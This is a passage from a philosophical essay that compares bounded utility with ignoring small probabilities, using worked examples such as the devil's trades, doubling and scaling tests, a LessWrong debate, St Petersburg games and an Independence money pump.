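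Beckstead and Thomas see an advantage in tail discounting's tendency to agree with expected value at middling probabilities, such as those of a coin toss. They also consider whether an agent with bounded utility could do the same by following Buchak's theory with a risk-seeking function r. They say it could, but that it would then be implausibly risk-seeking in ordinary cases. With our numbers, the bounded agent would need r(½) to be above 0.999 to choose an even chance of saving 10²⁰ lives over saving 10¹² for sure. It would then also give up 1,000 sure lives for an even chance of saving 1,002.

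### Where each agent stops trading

Each of the devil's trades raises the payoff and lowers its probability, so the trades show which of the two each agent responds to. Deal n promises 10ⁿ years of happy life with probability 0.999ⁿ. A reader of another blog post, *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had given essentially the same argument in "The Lifespan Dilemma", which credits a comment by Wei Dai.

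The bounded agent likes deal 12 best:

| Deal | Probability | Utility of the payoff | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.98905 | 990.10 million | 979.26 million |
| 12 | 0.98807 | 999.00 million | 987.08 million |
| 13 | 0.98708 | 999.90 million | 986.98 million |

The agent therefore stops with a 98.8% chance of 10¹² years. It takes the next trade only if 0.999 · u(10N) is greater than u(N), where N is the number of years on its present ticket. With the agent's formula, this simplifies to N < 899K, or 899 billion years. This holds for deal 11 but not for deal 12 or any later deal.

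For the threshold agent, each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 for as long as the probability stays at or above one in a million. The last such deal is the largest whole number n for which 0.999ⁿ ≥ 10⁻⁶. Taking logarithms gives

n ≤ ln(10⁶) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 13.8155 / 0.0010005 ≈ 13,808.6,

so the agent stops at deal 13,808, which has a probability of 1.0006 in a million. Deal 13,809 has a probability of 0.9996 in a million, and the agent considers it worse than the single sure year it started with. Tail discounting with the same threshold leads to the same stopping point. Although it gives deal 13,808 a weight of only about 0.0006 in a million, the weight of deal 13,807 is less than three times as large, and its payoff is ten times smaller.

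The agents value the final tickets very differently. The bounded agent considers deal 13,808 about as good as 1,001 years for certain, and only slightly better than deal 3.

Changing the devil's terms shows that the bounded agent responds mainly to the size of the payoff and the threshold agent only to its probability. If every trade multiplied the payoff by 1,000 instead of ten, the bounded agent would reach 10¹² years at deal 4 and stop there, while the threshold agent would still stop at deal 13,808. If every trade multiplied the payoff by ten but lowered the probability by 1%, the threshold agent would stop at deal 1,374, and the bounded agent would stop at deal 11, one deal earlier than under the original terms. Changing K or the threshold also moves the two stopping points by very different amounts. With K at 10¹⁹, the bounded agent would stop at deal 22, while dividing the threshold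 by ten would let the threshold agent accept about 2,300 more trades.

Neither stopping point looks attractive. The bounded agent turns down ten times as many years of life to avoid a 0.1% loss of probability, and the threshold agent ends up almost certain to die that night.

### The doubling test

We can also tell the agents apart without using small probabilities. We start with a sure gain and find a prize large enough that the agent is indifferent between the sure gain and an even chance of winning the prize or getting nothing. We then make that prize the new sure gain and repeat. Each new prize must have twice the utility of the one before.

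Suppose the bounded agent starts with a gain whose utility is 1, which is almost exactly one life, and each new prize doubles the utility. The prize is 1,024 lives after ten doublings and about 1.05 million after twenty. As the utility levels off, the number of lives has to more than double each time. The prize is about 367 million lives after 28 doublings and about 1.16 billion after 29, when its utility is 2²⁹ = 536,870,912. The next prize would need a utility of 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, but the agent's utility never reaches one billion, so it would rather save 1.16 billion people for certain than have an even chance of saving any number.

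For the threshold agent, doubling the number of lives always gives a better prize. Every gamble has an even chance of success, so no probability falls below the agent's threshold. Its unbounded utility therefore affects its choices even when it ignores no outcomes.

A much higher bound doesn't allow many more doublings. With K at 10¹⁹, there are 63. The bounded agent also runs out of good enough prizes at higher odds. If K is 10⁹ and each prize at a probability of 99% must be as good as the previous one for certain, the agent can take 2,061 steps.

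Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, use a similar comparison to define "twice as good". With staying at home as the baseline, the aquarium is twice as good as the park if a coin flip between the aquarium and home is neither better nor worse than a certain visit to the park. Their Limitedness condition rules out any endless sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. The bounded agent satisfies this condition, but the threshold agent does not. The number of doublings open to the bounded agent depends on the baseline. If a billion lives are already safe, for example, it can start with one additional life and double 30 times.

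Running out of doublings doesn't prove that an agent has bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to going to the park for certain. If the aquarium, the park and home are the only outcomes, nothing is twice as good for her as the aquarium, so she satisfies Limitedness. But no ordinary numbers can represent her preferences as expected utility, and she takes the kind of long shot that a bound is supposed to rule out. We can infer bounded utility from the doubling test only if we already know that the agent maximises expected utility with ordinary numbers.

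It also matters whether the agent gets each prize for certain before the next doubling. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defines unbounded utility by an endless chain of even-odds comparisons, but explains the chain with compounded odds, in which the first outcome is worse than a 1/2 chance of the second, which is worse than a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on. The two versions are equivalent for an agent that satisfies Independence, but not for the threshold agent. It values a 1/524,288 chance of saving 524,288 people the same as saving one for certain, but after one more doubling the chance is 1/1,048,576 and the agent ignores it.

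| Number of doublings | Each prize becomes certain before the next | Odds compound |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent | 29 | 29 |
| Threshold agent | no limit | 19 |

When the odds are compounded, the bounded agent accepts smaller chances than the threshold agent does. It considers a 1/536,870,912 chance of saving about 1.16 billion people exactly as good as saving one person for certain.

### The scaling test

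Compounding affects the threshold agent because multiplying the probabilities of both prizes by the same number can change which prospect it prefers. In the simplest example, the agent first chooses between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving three. We then multiply both probabilities by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Choice | Bounded agent | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life for certain, or a ½ chance of 3 | 1 against 1.5 | 1 against 1.5 |
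| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of 1 life, or 0.75 × 10⁻⁶ chance of 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ against 0 |

Both agents choose the chance of three lives in the original choice. In the scaled-down choice, the bounded agent still does, but the threshold agent switches to the chance of one life because 0.75 in a million is below its threshold.

No expected utility maximiser can make both of the threshold agent's choices. Suppose that some utility function u accounted for them. The original choice would require

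½ · u(3) + ½ · u(0) > u(1).

Let s be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The scaled-down choice would require

s · u(1) + (1 − s) · u(0) > ½s · u(3) + (1 − ½s) · u(0).

If we subtract u(0) from both sides and divide by s, this becomes

u(1) − u(0) > ½ · u(3) − ½ · u(0),

or u(1) > ½ · u(3) + ½ · u(0), which contradicts the original choice. The proof uses no facts about u except that each outcome has the same utility in both choices. It therefore applies whether u is bounded or unbounded, and whether it is straight or curved. No utility function reproduces the threshold agent's choices as expected utility.

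*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* calls this kind of reversal "pretty bizarre behavior" and considers ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded utility. But the reversal is easy to miss, because with the numbers above it occurs only if the scaling factor is at least one in a million and below two in a million. At two in a million or more, the agent counts both prizes and chooses the chance of three lives. Below one in a million, it ignores both and is indifferent, unless it breaks ties by expected utility, in which case it also chooses the chance of three lives. Tail discounting extends the range up to four in a million because it also reduces the weight of probabilities just above the threshold.

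An experimenter who didn't know the threshold could look for it more easily by starting with a less likely prize. Suppose the original choice is between saving one life for certain and a one in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. The threshold agent gambles, but it switches to the other option at any scaling factor from one in a million up to, but not including, one in 1,000.

Rules that ignore improbable states can respond differently. Suppose an agent uses Pairwise State Discounting with a threshold of one in a million, and the same draw decides both prizes after their chances are scaled down. One option saves one life in two states, each with a probability of 0.75 in a million, while the other saves three lives in one of those states. The agent ignores both states, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of three lives, so there is no reversal. But if we lower the original chance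 of saving three lives to 40% and use a scaling factor of two in a million, the two states have probabilities of 0.8 and 1.2 in a million. The agent then ignores only the first, which is the only state in which three lives are saved, so the reversal occurs again.

Economists have used the scaling test for decades to check whether people show the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox. In the standard effect, people originally choose the sure gain, but choose the riskier option when the probabilities are scaled down. The threshold agent does the opposite. A survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, covers 143 experimental designs and reports the standard effect in 85, the reverse in 15 and neither in 43.

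These results suggest that many people don't maximise expected utility, but random errors could explain some of the apparent reversals. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes random errors of the same size in both choices. Scaling down the probabilities brings the options' expected utilities closer together, so errors affect the choice more often. The person might usually choose the sure gain in the original choice but choose almost at random in the scaled-down one, which would look like a weak common ratio effect. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore recommends a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if the option chosen more than half the time changes. By this test, 41% of the 143 studies show the standard effect and 7% show the reverse. In newer data from McGranaghan and colleagues,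 who used a wider range of payoffs and probabilities, each effect appears in about 10% of cases.

The threshold agent would show neither effect in an experiment whose probabilities are all above one in a million, so the reverse effects aren't evidence that people have a threshold like that agent's. An experiment with probabilities below one in a million would also need high stakes. In our scaled-down choice, the options differ by about a millionth of a life, so small errors would hide either agent's preference. Multiplying the numbers of lives by a million fixes this. The threshold agent then values the scaled-down options at 1.5 lives and nothing, and the bounded agent values them at about 1.5 and 2.2 units of utility.

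### What refusals reveal

We can tell much less about which kind of agent we have if we see only which long shots it refuses. Suppose an agent makes the first two choices in the table of four, declining the opening bet but giving up one sure life for a 10% chance of saving 100. A bounded agent with the same formula would make both choices with any K from just above 10 to just below 10²⁰. A threshold agent would make both with any threshold above 10⁻²⁰ and up to 10%. The two choices therefore fit either explanation, and leave a range of about nineteen orders of magnitude for K or the threshold.

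More refusals would narrow both ranges without showing which explanation is correct. Suppose the agent refuses every prize with a probability below one in a million when the alternative is saving one life for certain. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would do this, but so would a bounded agent with K = 999,999, whose cut-off for one sure life is 1/(1 + 999,999), or one in a million.

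Even years of watching which bets the two agents accept may not tell them apart. Let ε be one in a million. To give up one sure life, the bounded agent with K = 999,999 requires a prize of (1 − ε)/(p − ε) lives at any probability p above ε. An agent that uses tail discounting with threshold ε requires (1 − 2ε)/(p − ε), for p up to 1 − ε. The two prizes differ by about one part in a million. At a probability of two in a million, the bounded agent requires 999,999 lives and the tail discounter requires 999,998.

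A simple threshold rule is easier to tell apart from a bound because it gives full weight to probabilities above the threshold. At a probability of two in a million, an agent following this rule needs a prize of only 500,000 lives to accept the gamble. But someone who only saw the agent refuse every prize would not learn how it treats probabilities above the threshold.

Changing the sure gain separates them more reliably. If the sure gain is 1,000 lives, the bounded agent with K = 999,999 has a cut-off of about one in 1,000, so it refuses every prize at odds of one in 2,000. At those odds, the threshold agent accepts any prize above two million lives, and the agent that uses tail discounting accepts once the prize is slightly larger than that.

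When both agents refuse a deal, asking them for less can also tell them apart. Our original agents both turn down Bostrom's mugger, who wants a wallet worth a day of happy life. But his offer is worth about three seconds of happy life to the bounded agent and nothing to the threshold agent. If he asked for something worth one second instead, the bounded agent would hand it over and the threshold agent would still refuse.

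## The charge that it is bounded utility in disguise

Many people think that ignoring small probabilities is just a roundabout way of bounding utility, even though the bounded agent and the threshold agent choose differently in several bets. They have given at least four arguments, most of which appear in the comments on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post about Pascal's mugging.

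### The exchange under Sotala's post

Sotala wanted a principled reason to ignore some probabilities. His reason was that the long-run argument for expected value fails when a bet is so unlikely to pay off that an agent who accepted one like it every second for 60 years would almost certainly never win.

He therefore proposed the lifetime method of setting a threshold, in which an agent ignores a probability if it can expect less than one success from all its chances to take a deal at those odds. In his example, a life lasts 1,000 units of time. One action takes five units and succeeds one time in 100, so the agent could try it 200 times and expect two successes, and it counts that action in full. Another takes three units and has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of an unimaginably large payoff. The agent could try it 333 times and expect about 3 × 10⁻¹² successes, so it ignores the payoff. Sotala admitted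 that a limit of one success was probably too high, since people who followed it would see no reason to wear seat belts.

One commenter replied that this was "just a complicated way of saying" that we should use bounded utility. Sotala answered that nothing in his approach requires a bound when the probabilities are large enough to count. Another commenter thought the proposal had "nothing to do with bounded utility", because Sotala's agent can always care about saving more lives and merely declines bets that will almost certainly fail. A third, Evand, thought the two approaches looked similar but led to different behaviour when the probabilities of both prizes fall together.

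The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. The commenter who saw no connection believed that an agent with bounded utility stops caring once it has saved enough people. When the critic explained that such an agent's utility can keep rising towards a limit, the commenter objected that the agent would refuse to take a 1% risk of losing 1,000 people in order to save 2,000. The critic answered that it would be silly to set the bound that low. An agent using the bounded agent's formula would refuse only if K were below about 20 lives.

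The critic conceded that Evand's distinction was "mathematically correct", and asked instead why anyone would prefer Sotala's rule to a bound on utility, which also rules out long shots and doesn't make preferences reverse when probabilities shrink. This is a different complaint, because a rule can't be both worse than bounded utility and the same thing.

Sotala gave two reasons for his preference. He wanted utility to be proportional to the number of lives saved, and he had started from the fact that most people ignore small enough probabilities in practice. He looked for a principle behind this practice only after a reader, RyanCarey, told him it seemed ad hoc. He also granted that human utility functions are probably bounded, but did not want an AI's to be, in case it discounted his family's well-being because a billion other people were already doing well. With K at one billion and a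 billion lives already secure, each further life counts for only a quarter as much as the first. But the discount is the same whoever is helped next, so it doesn't change which of two people an AI would help when the outcomes are certain. It could matter if the AI were unsure how many others were doing well, as in the "Lingering doubt" case.

### From refusing bets to limiting prizes

The critic's original argument infers what an agent values from what it refuses. Spelled out for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, it runs:

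1. The agent keeps one sure life rather than take a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of any prize, however large.
2. So it does not value any bet at 10⁻⁴⁰ as much as one life.
3. If it values no bet at 10⁻⁴⁰ that much, there is a limit to how much it values the prizes.
4. So its utility is bounded.

The third step moves from the value of bets to the value of prizes. If the agent multiplies each prize's utility by 10⁻⁴⁰, the step is sound, because no prize can then have more than 10⁴⁰ times the utility of one life. But the threshold agent multiplies by zero, so it would refuse every such bet even if the prizes' utility had no limit, and its refusals are not evidence of a limit. The argument is valid for an agent that maximises expected utility, but the dispute is about whether the threshold agent does so.

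The critic noticed the gap and offered to fill it with Independence, writing that an agent that wants to keep that axiom will need a bound for ordinary probabilities too. This is correct, and we can show it without mentioning utility. Suppose an agent prefers one sure life to a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of any prize, but for every sure gain, it prefers an even chance of some larger prize. Then it prefers an even chance of N₁ lives to one life, an even chance of N₂ to N₁ for certain, and so on. By Independence, it prefers a ¼ chance of N₂ to an even chance of N₁, and therefore to one life. After 133 steps, it prefers a 2⁻¹³³ chance of N₁₃₃ lives to one life. Since 10⁻⁴⁰ is greater than 2⁻¹³³, it should also prefer a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of N₁₃₃ to one life, which contradicts the first assumption. So an agent that obeys Independence and refuses every prize at 10⁻⁴⁰ must also, for some large enough sure gain, refuse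 every prize at even odds.

The threshold agent doesn't obey Independence, so it can accept prizes at even odds forever. Someone who thinks every agent should obey Independence can advise it to adopt a bound, but can't conclude that it already has one. *Against Expected Utility*, an online essay, rejects that advice and argues for changing the choice rule instead. It claims that an agent can be consistent without Independence if it picks one policy for all the decisions it will ever face, rather than making each decision in isolation.

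We could also defend the third step by describing outcomes more finely. Beckstead and Thomas mention the view, which they attribute to Stefánsson and Bradley, that facts about chances can themselves have value. On that view, saving 10¹⁰⁰ people against overwhelming odds could be a less valuable outcome than saving them after a coin toss. We could then describe the threshold agent as maximising expected utility, with a utility of zero for any number of lives saved against odds longer than a million to one. But this doesn't give the agent bounded utility, because the utility of lives saved at even odds still has no limit. It also makes the charge trivial, since we could redescribe almost any pattern of choices this way.

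### What "twice the utility" means

The critic next argues that when someone says A has a utility of 5 and B has a utility of 10, this means only that they would like a 5% chance of B exactly as much as a 10% chance of A. Sotala's agent sometimes takes the larger chance and refuses the smaller one. The critic concludes that the agent can't mean anything by "twice the utility", and therefore can't mean anything by "unbounded utility" either.

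The commenters tested this definition on ice cream. The critic held that "I like vanilla twice as much as chocolate" has no meaning until we define it, and that the usual definition is indifference between chocolate for certain and an even chance of vanilla. A defender of Sotala's approach thought it obviously meant that one would trade two servings of chocolate for one of vanilla, with no probabilities involved. The critic replied that someone might like one experience twice as much as another even if each could happen only once in a lifetime, which would make such a trade impossible. That objection has some force for ice cream but less for lives, because the number of people who benefit provides a scale even if nobody gambles or trades.

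In reply, Evand accepts the critic's way of defining the phrase but denies that this makes it empty. An agent that ignores small probabilities sometimes refuses to trade for twice the utility at half the probability, but at ordinary odds it accepts, just as an expected utility maximiser would. The doubling test keeps every gamble at even odds, so it gives this agent a scale on which utility rises without limit.

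Using even odds to set the scale needs a justification. Any odds would give the same scale for an expected utility maximiser, but not for an agent that uses tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million. Measured at even odds, this agent treats saving 999,998 people as 999,998 times as good as saving one. Yet it is also indifferent between saving one person for sure and a one in 500,000 chance of saving 999,998, and measured at those odds, saving them is only 500,000 times as good. Even odds can also mislead. Someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² and u(n) = n is indifferent between saving ten people for sure and an even chance of saving 40. The doubling test would therefore make saving 40 people twice as good as saving ten, although the agent's own utility function makes it four times as good.

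Economists have a way around this, called the trade-off method, which compares gains while keeping the probabilities fixed. Suppose one coin toss saves 1,010 people on heads and nobody on tails, and another saves only 1,000 on heads. For the threshold agent, the second toss is equally good if it saves ten people on tails. If the first toss also saved ten on tails, the second would have to save 20. Moving from nobody to ten therefore makes up for the same loss on heads as moving from ten to 20, so saving 20 is twice as good as saving ten. With r(p) = p², the answers are 3⅓ and 6⅔, and the two steps are again equal. The method works because the unknown weight on heads is the same in both comparisons.

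So the threshold agent can say what it means by "twice the utility", but the critic is right that the phrase tells us less about this agent than about an expected utility maximiser. The utilities and probabilities are enough to work out which bets the maximiser will accept, while for the threshold agent we also need to know its threshold and how it treats probabilities near that threshold.

### Gambles without end

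A more ambitious argument is that coherence requires bounded utility. If the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to prospects with infinitely many outcomes, no agent that satisfies them has unbounded utility. A coherent agent that declines long shots must then have bounded utility, even if it believes it is ignoring improbable outcomes.

The proof uses a version of the St Petersburg game. Let saving nobody have a utility of zero, and suppose that utility has no upper bound.

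1. For every whole number n, there is a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Let G be a game that gives this prize if a coin first lands heads on toss n, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Let G_N be the same game, except that it pays nothing if the first heads comes after toss N. This prospect has finitely many outcomes, and each of the first N tosses contributes at least 1 to its expected utility, so its expected utility is at least N.
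3. G never turns out worse than G_N, so a chance p of playing G is at least as good as a chance p of playing G_N, which has an expected utility of at least pN.
4. Take any sure gain c and any p above zero. If N is greater than u(c)/p, then pN is greater than u(c). So any chance of playing G, however small, is better than c.
5. G is better than c, and c is better than nothing. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of G and nothing to be worse than c. By step 4, there is none.

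The proof needs only the usual theory for finite prospects, Continuity, and the assumption that one game is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse. It doesn't add up an infinite series or treat infinity as a utility. The same argument, applied to a game with terrible prizes, shows that utility must have a lower bound. Leonard Savage's axioms let us derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. They also imply that utility is bounded, because one of them covers acts with infinitely many outcomes.

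A defender of unbounded utility can refuse to extend the axioms to infinite prospects, but such prospects may be hard to avoid. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if paying the mugger might save 3^^^3 lives, there is also a less likely hypothesis on which refusing saves 3^^^^3, and a still less likely one on which paying saves even more, so the sum never converges. LessWrong's article on Pascal's mugging reports a theorem by Peter de Blanc to this effect. If an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and its utilities over certain inputs are unboundedly large, the expected utility of every option is undefined. The article warns that people sometimes misread the theorem as a proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent. It could equally be a reason not to assign probabilities that way.

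Unbounded utility also conflicts with dominance. Suppose one game saves 2, 4, 8, … people and another saves 1, 3, 7, … on the same coin tosses. The first game always saves one more person, but both have infinite expected utility, so an agent that goes by expected utility alone does not prefer the first. A one in a billion chance of playing the first game also has infinite expected utility, so the agent does not prefer playing it for certain. Beckstead and Thomas stress that problems of this kind come from recklessness and do not depend on expected utility theory. Their example is the generalised St Petersburg gamble, which a reckless agent would have to rank above itself.

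These are serious reasons for an expected utility maximiser to accept a bound, but they don't show that the threshold agent has one, because the proof fails for it at step 2. Only the first 19 tosses have probabilities of at least one in a million, so extending the game beyond them adds no value for this agent. If the game saves 1, 2, 4, 8, … people, the agent values it at about 9.5 lives and prefers saving ten for certain. It prefers playing to saving nine, but values an even chance of playing at only 4.5 lives, so there is a mixture worse than saving nine, as Continuity requires. The agent can have unbounded utility without contradiction because it doesn't maximise expected utility, even over finite prospects. It is not reckless, so the general argument from recklessness doesn't apply to it.

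Infinite games still cause some problems for the threshold agent. Suppose two games are identical except that one saves an extra person if the first heads comes on toss 30. The agent ignores that outcome in both games, so it is indifferent between them. Expected utility can't break the tie, because it is infinite for both games, so a defender would have to break ties by dominance instead. For the bounded agent, the extra person raises the game's expected utility by a tiny but definite amount, so it prefers that game.

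Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, challenges both agents by proving that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters and that number has no upper limit. Separability is the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same further prospect, perhaps in a distant galaxy, to both. Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant galaxies depends on a similar idea.

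His example uses three lotteries. W creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. X and Y also depend on a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, less one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Taken alone, X and Y each have a ½ chance of one life, a ¼ chance of three, a ⅛ chance of seven, and so on, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W are better than X and W together, which are better than X and Y together. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, so two copies of W would be better than themselves.

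Each of our agents has to give up Separability somewhere, and both do so at the same step:

| Combined prospect | Bounded agent | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|
| W and W, or X and Y | 56.8 | 38 |
| X and W | 56.4 | 36 |

Both agents prefer W to Y, but both would rather add Y to X than add W to X. The bounded agent does so because X and Y insure each other: whenever one creates a single life, the other creates more. The threshold agent, which is not averse to risk in that way, ranks X plus W lower because the bonus coin splits each outcome into two less probable ones, pushing one more toss below the threshold. The agents violate the same principle in the same case for different reasons, which is some evidence against the view that they follow the same rule.

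### Does the missing bound ever matter?

A critic who grants all this can still say that unbounded utility makes no practical difference. The threshold agent ignores enormous prizes when they are improbable, and the critic argues that in practice they always are. The upper part of the agent's utility function would then never affect a choice, so we might as well cut it off. In the LessWrong thread, the critic said that no situation involving 3^^^3 people would ever have a high probability. An opponent asked whether that would still be true if we discovered laws of physics that allowed infinite computing power.

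The critic is probably right about numbers like 3^^^3. But a bound low enough to imitate the threshold agent's refusals would also affect choices with much smaller stakes. Given a choice between saving 10¹² people for certain and an even chance of saving 10²⁰, the threshold agent gambles and the bounded agent takes the sure gain. They also differ when the choice is between a billion lives for certain and an even chance of three billion, because the bounded agent values the sure gain at 500 million and the gamble at 375 million.

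We could cut off the threshold agent's utility at 3^^^3 lives without changing any choice it will ever make. To that extent the charge of idleness is fair, and no behaviour could establish that someone's utility is unlimited. But such a bound wouldn't explain why the agent declines the opening bet. If the agent kept the bound and gave up its threshold, it would accept the bet, because 3^^^3 is far greater than 10²⁰.

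There is a more precise version of the claim that a bound could replace the threshold, and it is true for any one sure gain. Let ε be the threshold and c the sure gain. An expected utility maximiser declines every prize at or below ε if its utility is bounded by u(c)/ε, since the best it could hope for is then ε · u(c)/ε = u(c). With the bounded agent's formula, the matching K is c(1 − ε)/ε. For a threshold of one in a million, that is 999,999 times the sure gain:

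| Sure gain, c | Matching K | Cut-off for one sure life with that K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 999,999 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 lives | about 10⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million lives | about 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² |
| 8 billion lives | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Each K gives the right cut-off only for its own row, except at a probability of exactly one in a million, which the threshold agent still counts. For a single bound M to work in every row, u(c)/M would have to equal ε for every sure gain c, which would make all sure gains equally good.

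The mismatch is worst for small sacrifices. Suppose the threshold agent cares only about money and won't pay a cent for a chance of winning below one in a million, however large the prize. The bound that matches this refusal is a million cents, or $10,000. An expected utility maximiser whose utility rose in proportion to money up to $10,000 and then stopped would keep a sure $6,000 rather than take an even chance of all the money in the world. The threshold agent would take that chance.

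A critic could reproduce the cut-offs by letting the bound change with the sure gain on offer, but an expected utility maximiser has one utility function for all its choices. With a changing bound, the utility of saving a billion people would be about 999,000 when the alternative is saving one person and about 500 million when it is saving 1,000. In many choices, both options are also gambles, so there is no sure gain to set the bound.

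### The charge in reverse

A bound on utility can also look like a probability threshold, as the critic openly said in the thread. With a maximum utility of 1,000, a one in a billion chance of anything adds at most a millionth of a unit to an option's expected utility, so the agent "more or less" stops caring about very low probabilities. One could therefore accuse supporters of bounded utility of ignoring small probabilities and presenting this as a view about outcomes.

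An opponent replied, "If you want to just stop caring about really low probability events ..." An agent with bounded utility becomes nearly indifferent to further gains when its utility is already very high, even if those gains are probable. Its neglect of some improbable events is a side effect.

The cut-offs support this reply. A threshold that imitated the bounded agent would have to rise with the sure gain, reaching 0.999 when 10¹² lives are at stake. A rule with that threshold would ignore large probabilities as well as small ones. The bounded agent also never treats a probability as zero, even one as small as the mugger's.

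Bounded utility and ignoring improbable outcomes also give different reasons for refusing a gamble. Beckstead and Thomas call bounded value perhaps the most natural explanation for timidity. If a payoff is already nearly as good as a payoff can be, multiplying it by ten adds too little to justify even a slight extra risk. This reason concerns the outcomes and would apply at any odds. The threshold agent refuses because success is too unlikely, whatever the prize.

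The reverse charge may still be true of some people's motives. Someone might think that the trillionth life matters as much as the first, dislike the opening bet, and choose a bound only because it declines the bet without violating Independence. Such a person is using the bound to ignore a long shot. Others hold the bound sincerely. The critic in the thread claimed not to care about the difference between 3^^^^^3 and 3^^^^^^3 people even if the probability were 100%, and thought nobody else did either. The opponent replied that we should always value the larger number proportionally more, however badly we picture it. We could tell the two kinds of people apart by offering them a choice between 10¹² lives for certain and an even chance of 10²⁰. Someone who sincerely holds a bound at the bounded agent's level should be content with the 10¹² lives. Someone who regards that answer as an unfortunate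 side effect never believed that the bound describes how good outcomes are.

### Which part is about words

In much of the exchange, the commenters used "utility" in different senses. Sotala's defenders meant value when they asked why two lives should not be twice as valuable as one. The critic replied that people do not prefer saving 100,000 lives ten times as much as saving 10,000, but this was a claim about von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which describes the odds a person would accept. Someone can value two lives twice as much as one and still have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that does not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved.

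The two senses of "utility" are easy to mix up, as another reader did in proposing to squeeze an unbounded utility function into a finite interval. Someone objected with a choice between two buttons. One cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer, and the other cures 1,000,000 and pays the person who presses it a dollar. The objector feared that near a bound, an extra life might add less than a dollar does. The reader replied that the values are added before squeezing, on the unbounded scale, where a life might count for ten million units and a dollar for one. The total for 1,000,001 lives is higher, and squeezing preserves the order. The agent therefore has an unbounded function that measures how good outcomes are and a bounded one that it uses for bets, and the reader called both "utility".

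Russell divides recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, into an idea about value and an idea about risk. The first is that some outcomes are extremely good, and the second is that an absurdly small chance of such an outcome can be worth a large sacrifice. One can reject the idea about value by holding that value is bounded. One can reject the idea about risk either by separating utility from value and bounding only utility, or by discounting small probabilities. So if value is unlimited and the bounded agent is averse to risk about value, that agent rejects the idea about risk, as the threshold agent does. The two agents agree about how good every outcome is but weigh risks differently.

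| Sense of "utility" | Bounded agent that is risk-averse about value | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | unlimited | unlimited |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | bounded | none fits its choices |
| The number in its own choice rule | bounded | unlimited |

The threshold agent doesn't have bounded utility in any of these senses. But the critic has a point about the middle row. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, bounded or unbounded, reproduces the agent's choices, so it doesn't have unbounded utility in that sense either. If we reserve "utility" for that sense, we should say that the agent has no utility function, and describe it by its threshold and the value it places on outcomes.

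Russell adds that not every theory lets us separate value from attitudes to risk. Those who agree with Broome that "how much better?" may have no clear meaning apart from choices under risk could leave out the top row. That would remove one way of describing what the agents share, but their choices would stay the same. The threshold agent would still give up 10¹² sure lives for an even chance of 10²⁰, and the bounded agent would still keep them.

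## What it costs to violate Independence

The threshold agent can prefer one prospect to another and then reverse that preference when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. This reversal violates Independence, and a trader who knows about it can take something from the agent and give nothing in return. Kosonen works out how in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, a thesis chapter published in 2024. Ignoring small probabilities can also harm the agent when nobody is trying to exploit it, because many small risks come one at a time and the agent ignores each one.

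### The Independence money pump

Suppose the threshold agent has ten doses of a medicine, each of which will save one life. It also has a ticket that saves ten million people if a certain event happens, and the event has a probability of 1.5 in a million. An exploiter plans two offers, and the agent knows about both from the start:

1. Before anyone knows whether the event will happen, he asks for the ten doses. If he gets them, he goes away and the agent keeps the ticket.
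2. If the agent refuses and the event happens, he offers to exchange the ten million sure lives for an even chance of saving 30 million.

The agent uses backward induction, predicting what it would do at the last choice and using that prediction at the first. By the second offer, the event has happened, so no small probabilities remain. An even chance of 30 million lives is worth 15 million lives, so the agent accepts the exchange.

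At the first offer, the agent therefore knows that refusing will lead to the exchange. From the start, the exchange offers a 0.75 in a million chance of saving 30 million people. The agent ignores this chance because it is below its threshold, so refusing is worth only the ten lives the doses would save. Handing over the doses leaves a 1.5 in a million chance of saving ten million people, which the agent counts and values at 15 lives, so it hands them over.

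| Plan | Lives saved if the event happens | Lives saved if it doesn't | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000,000 | 0 | 15 |
| Refuse, then exchange | 30,000,010 or 10, at even odds | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse both offers | 10,000,010 | 10 | 25 |

The agent follows the first plan. Whatever happens, it saves ten fewer people than it would have saved by refusing both offers.

Other versions of the rule have the same problem. An agent that uses Stochastic Discounting also gives up the ten doses. Under Tail Discounting, only the 0.5 in a million probability above the threshold counts, so the agent would give up four doses but not ten. The problem arises for Pairwise State Discounting with slightly different numbers, such as an event with a probability of two in a million and an exchange that offers a 40% chance of 30 million.

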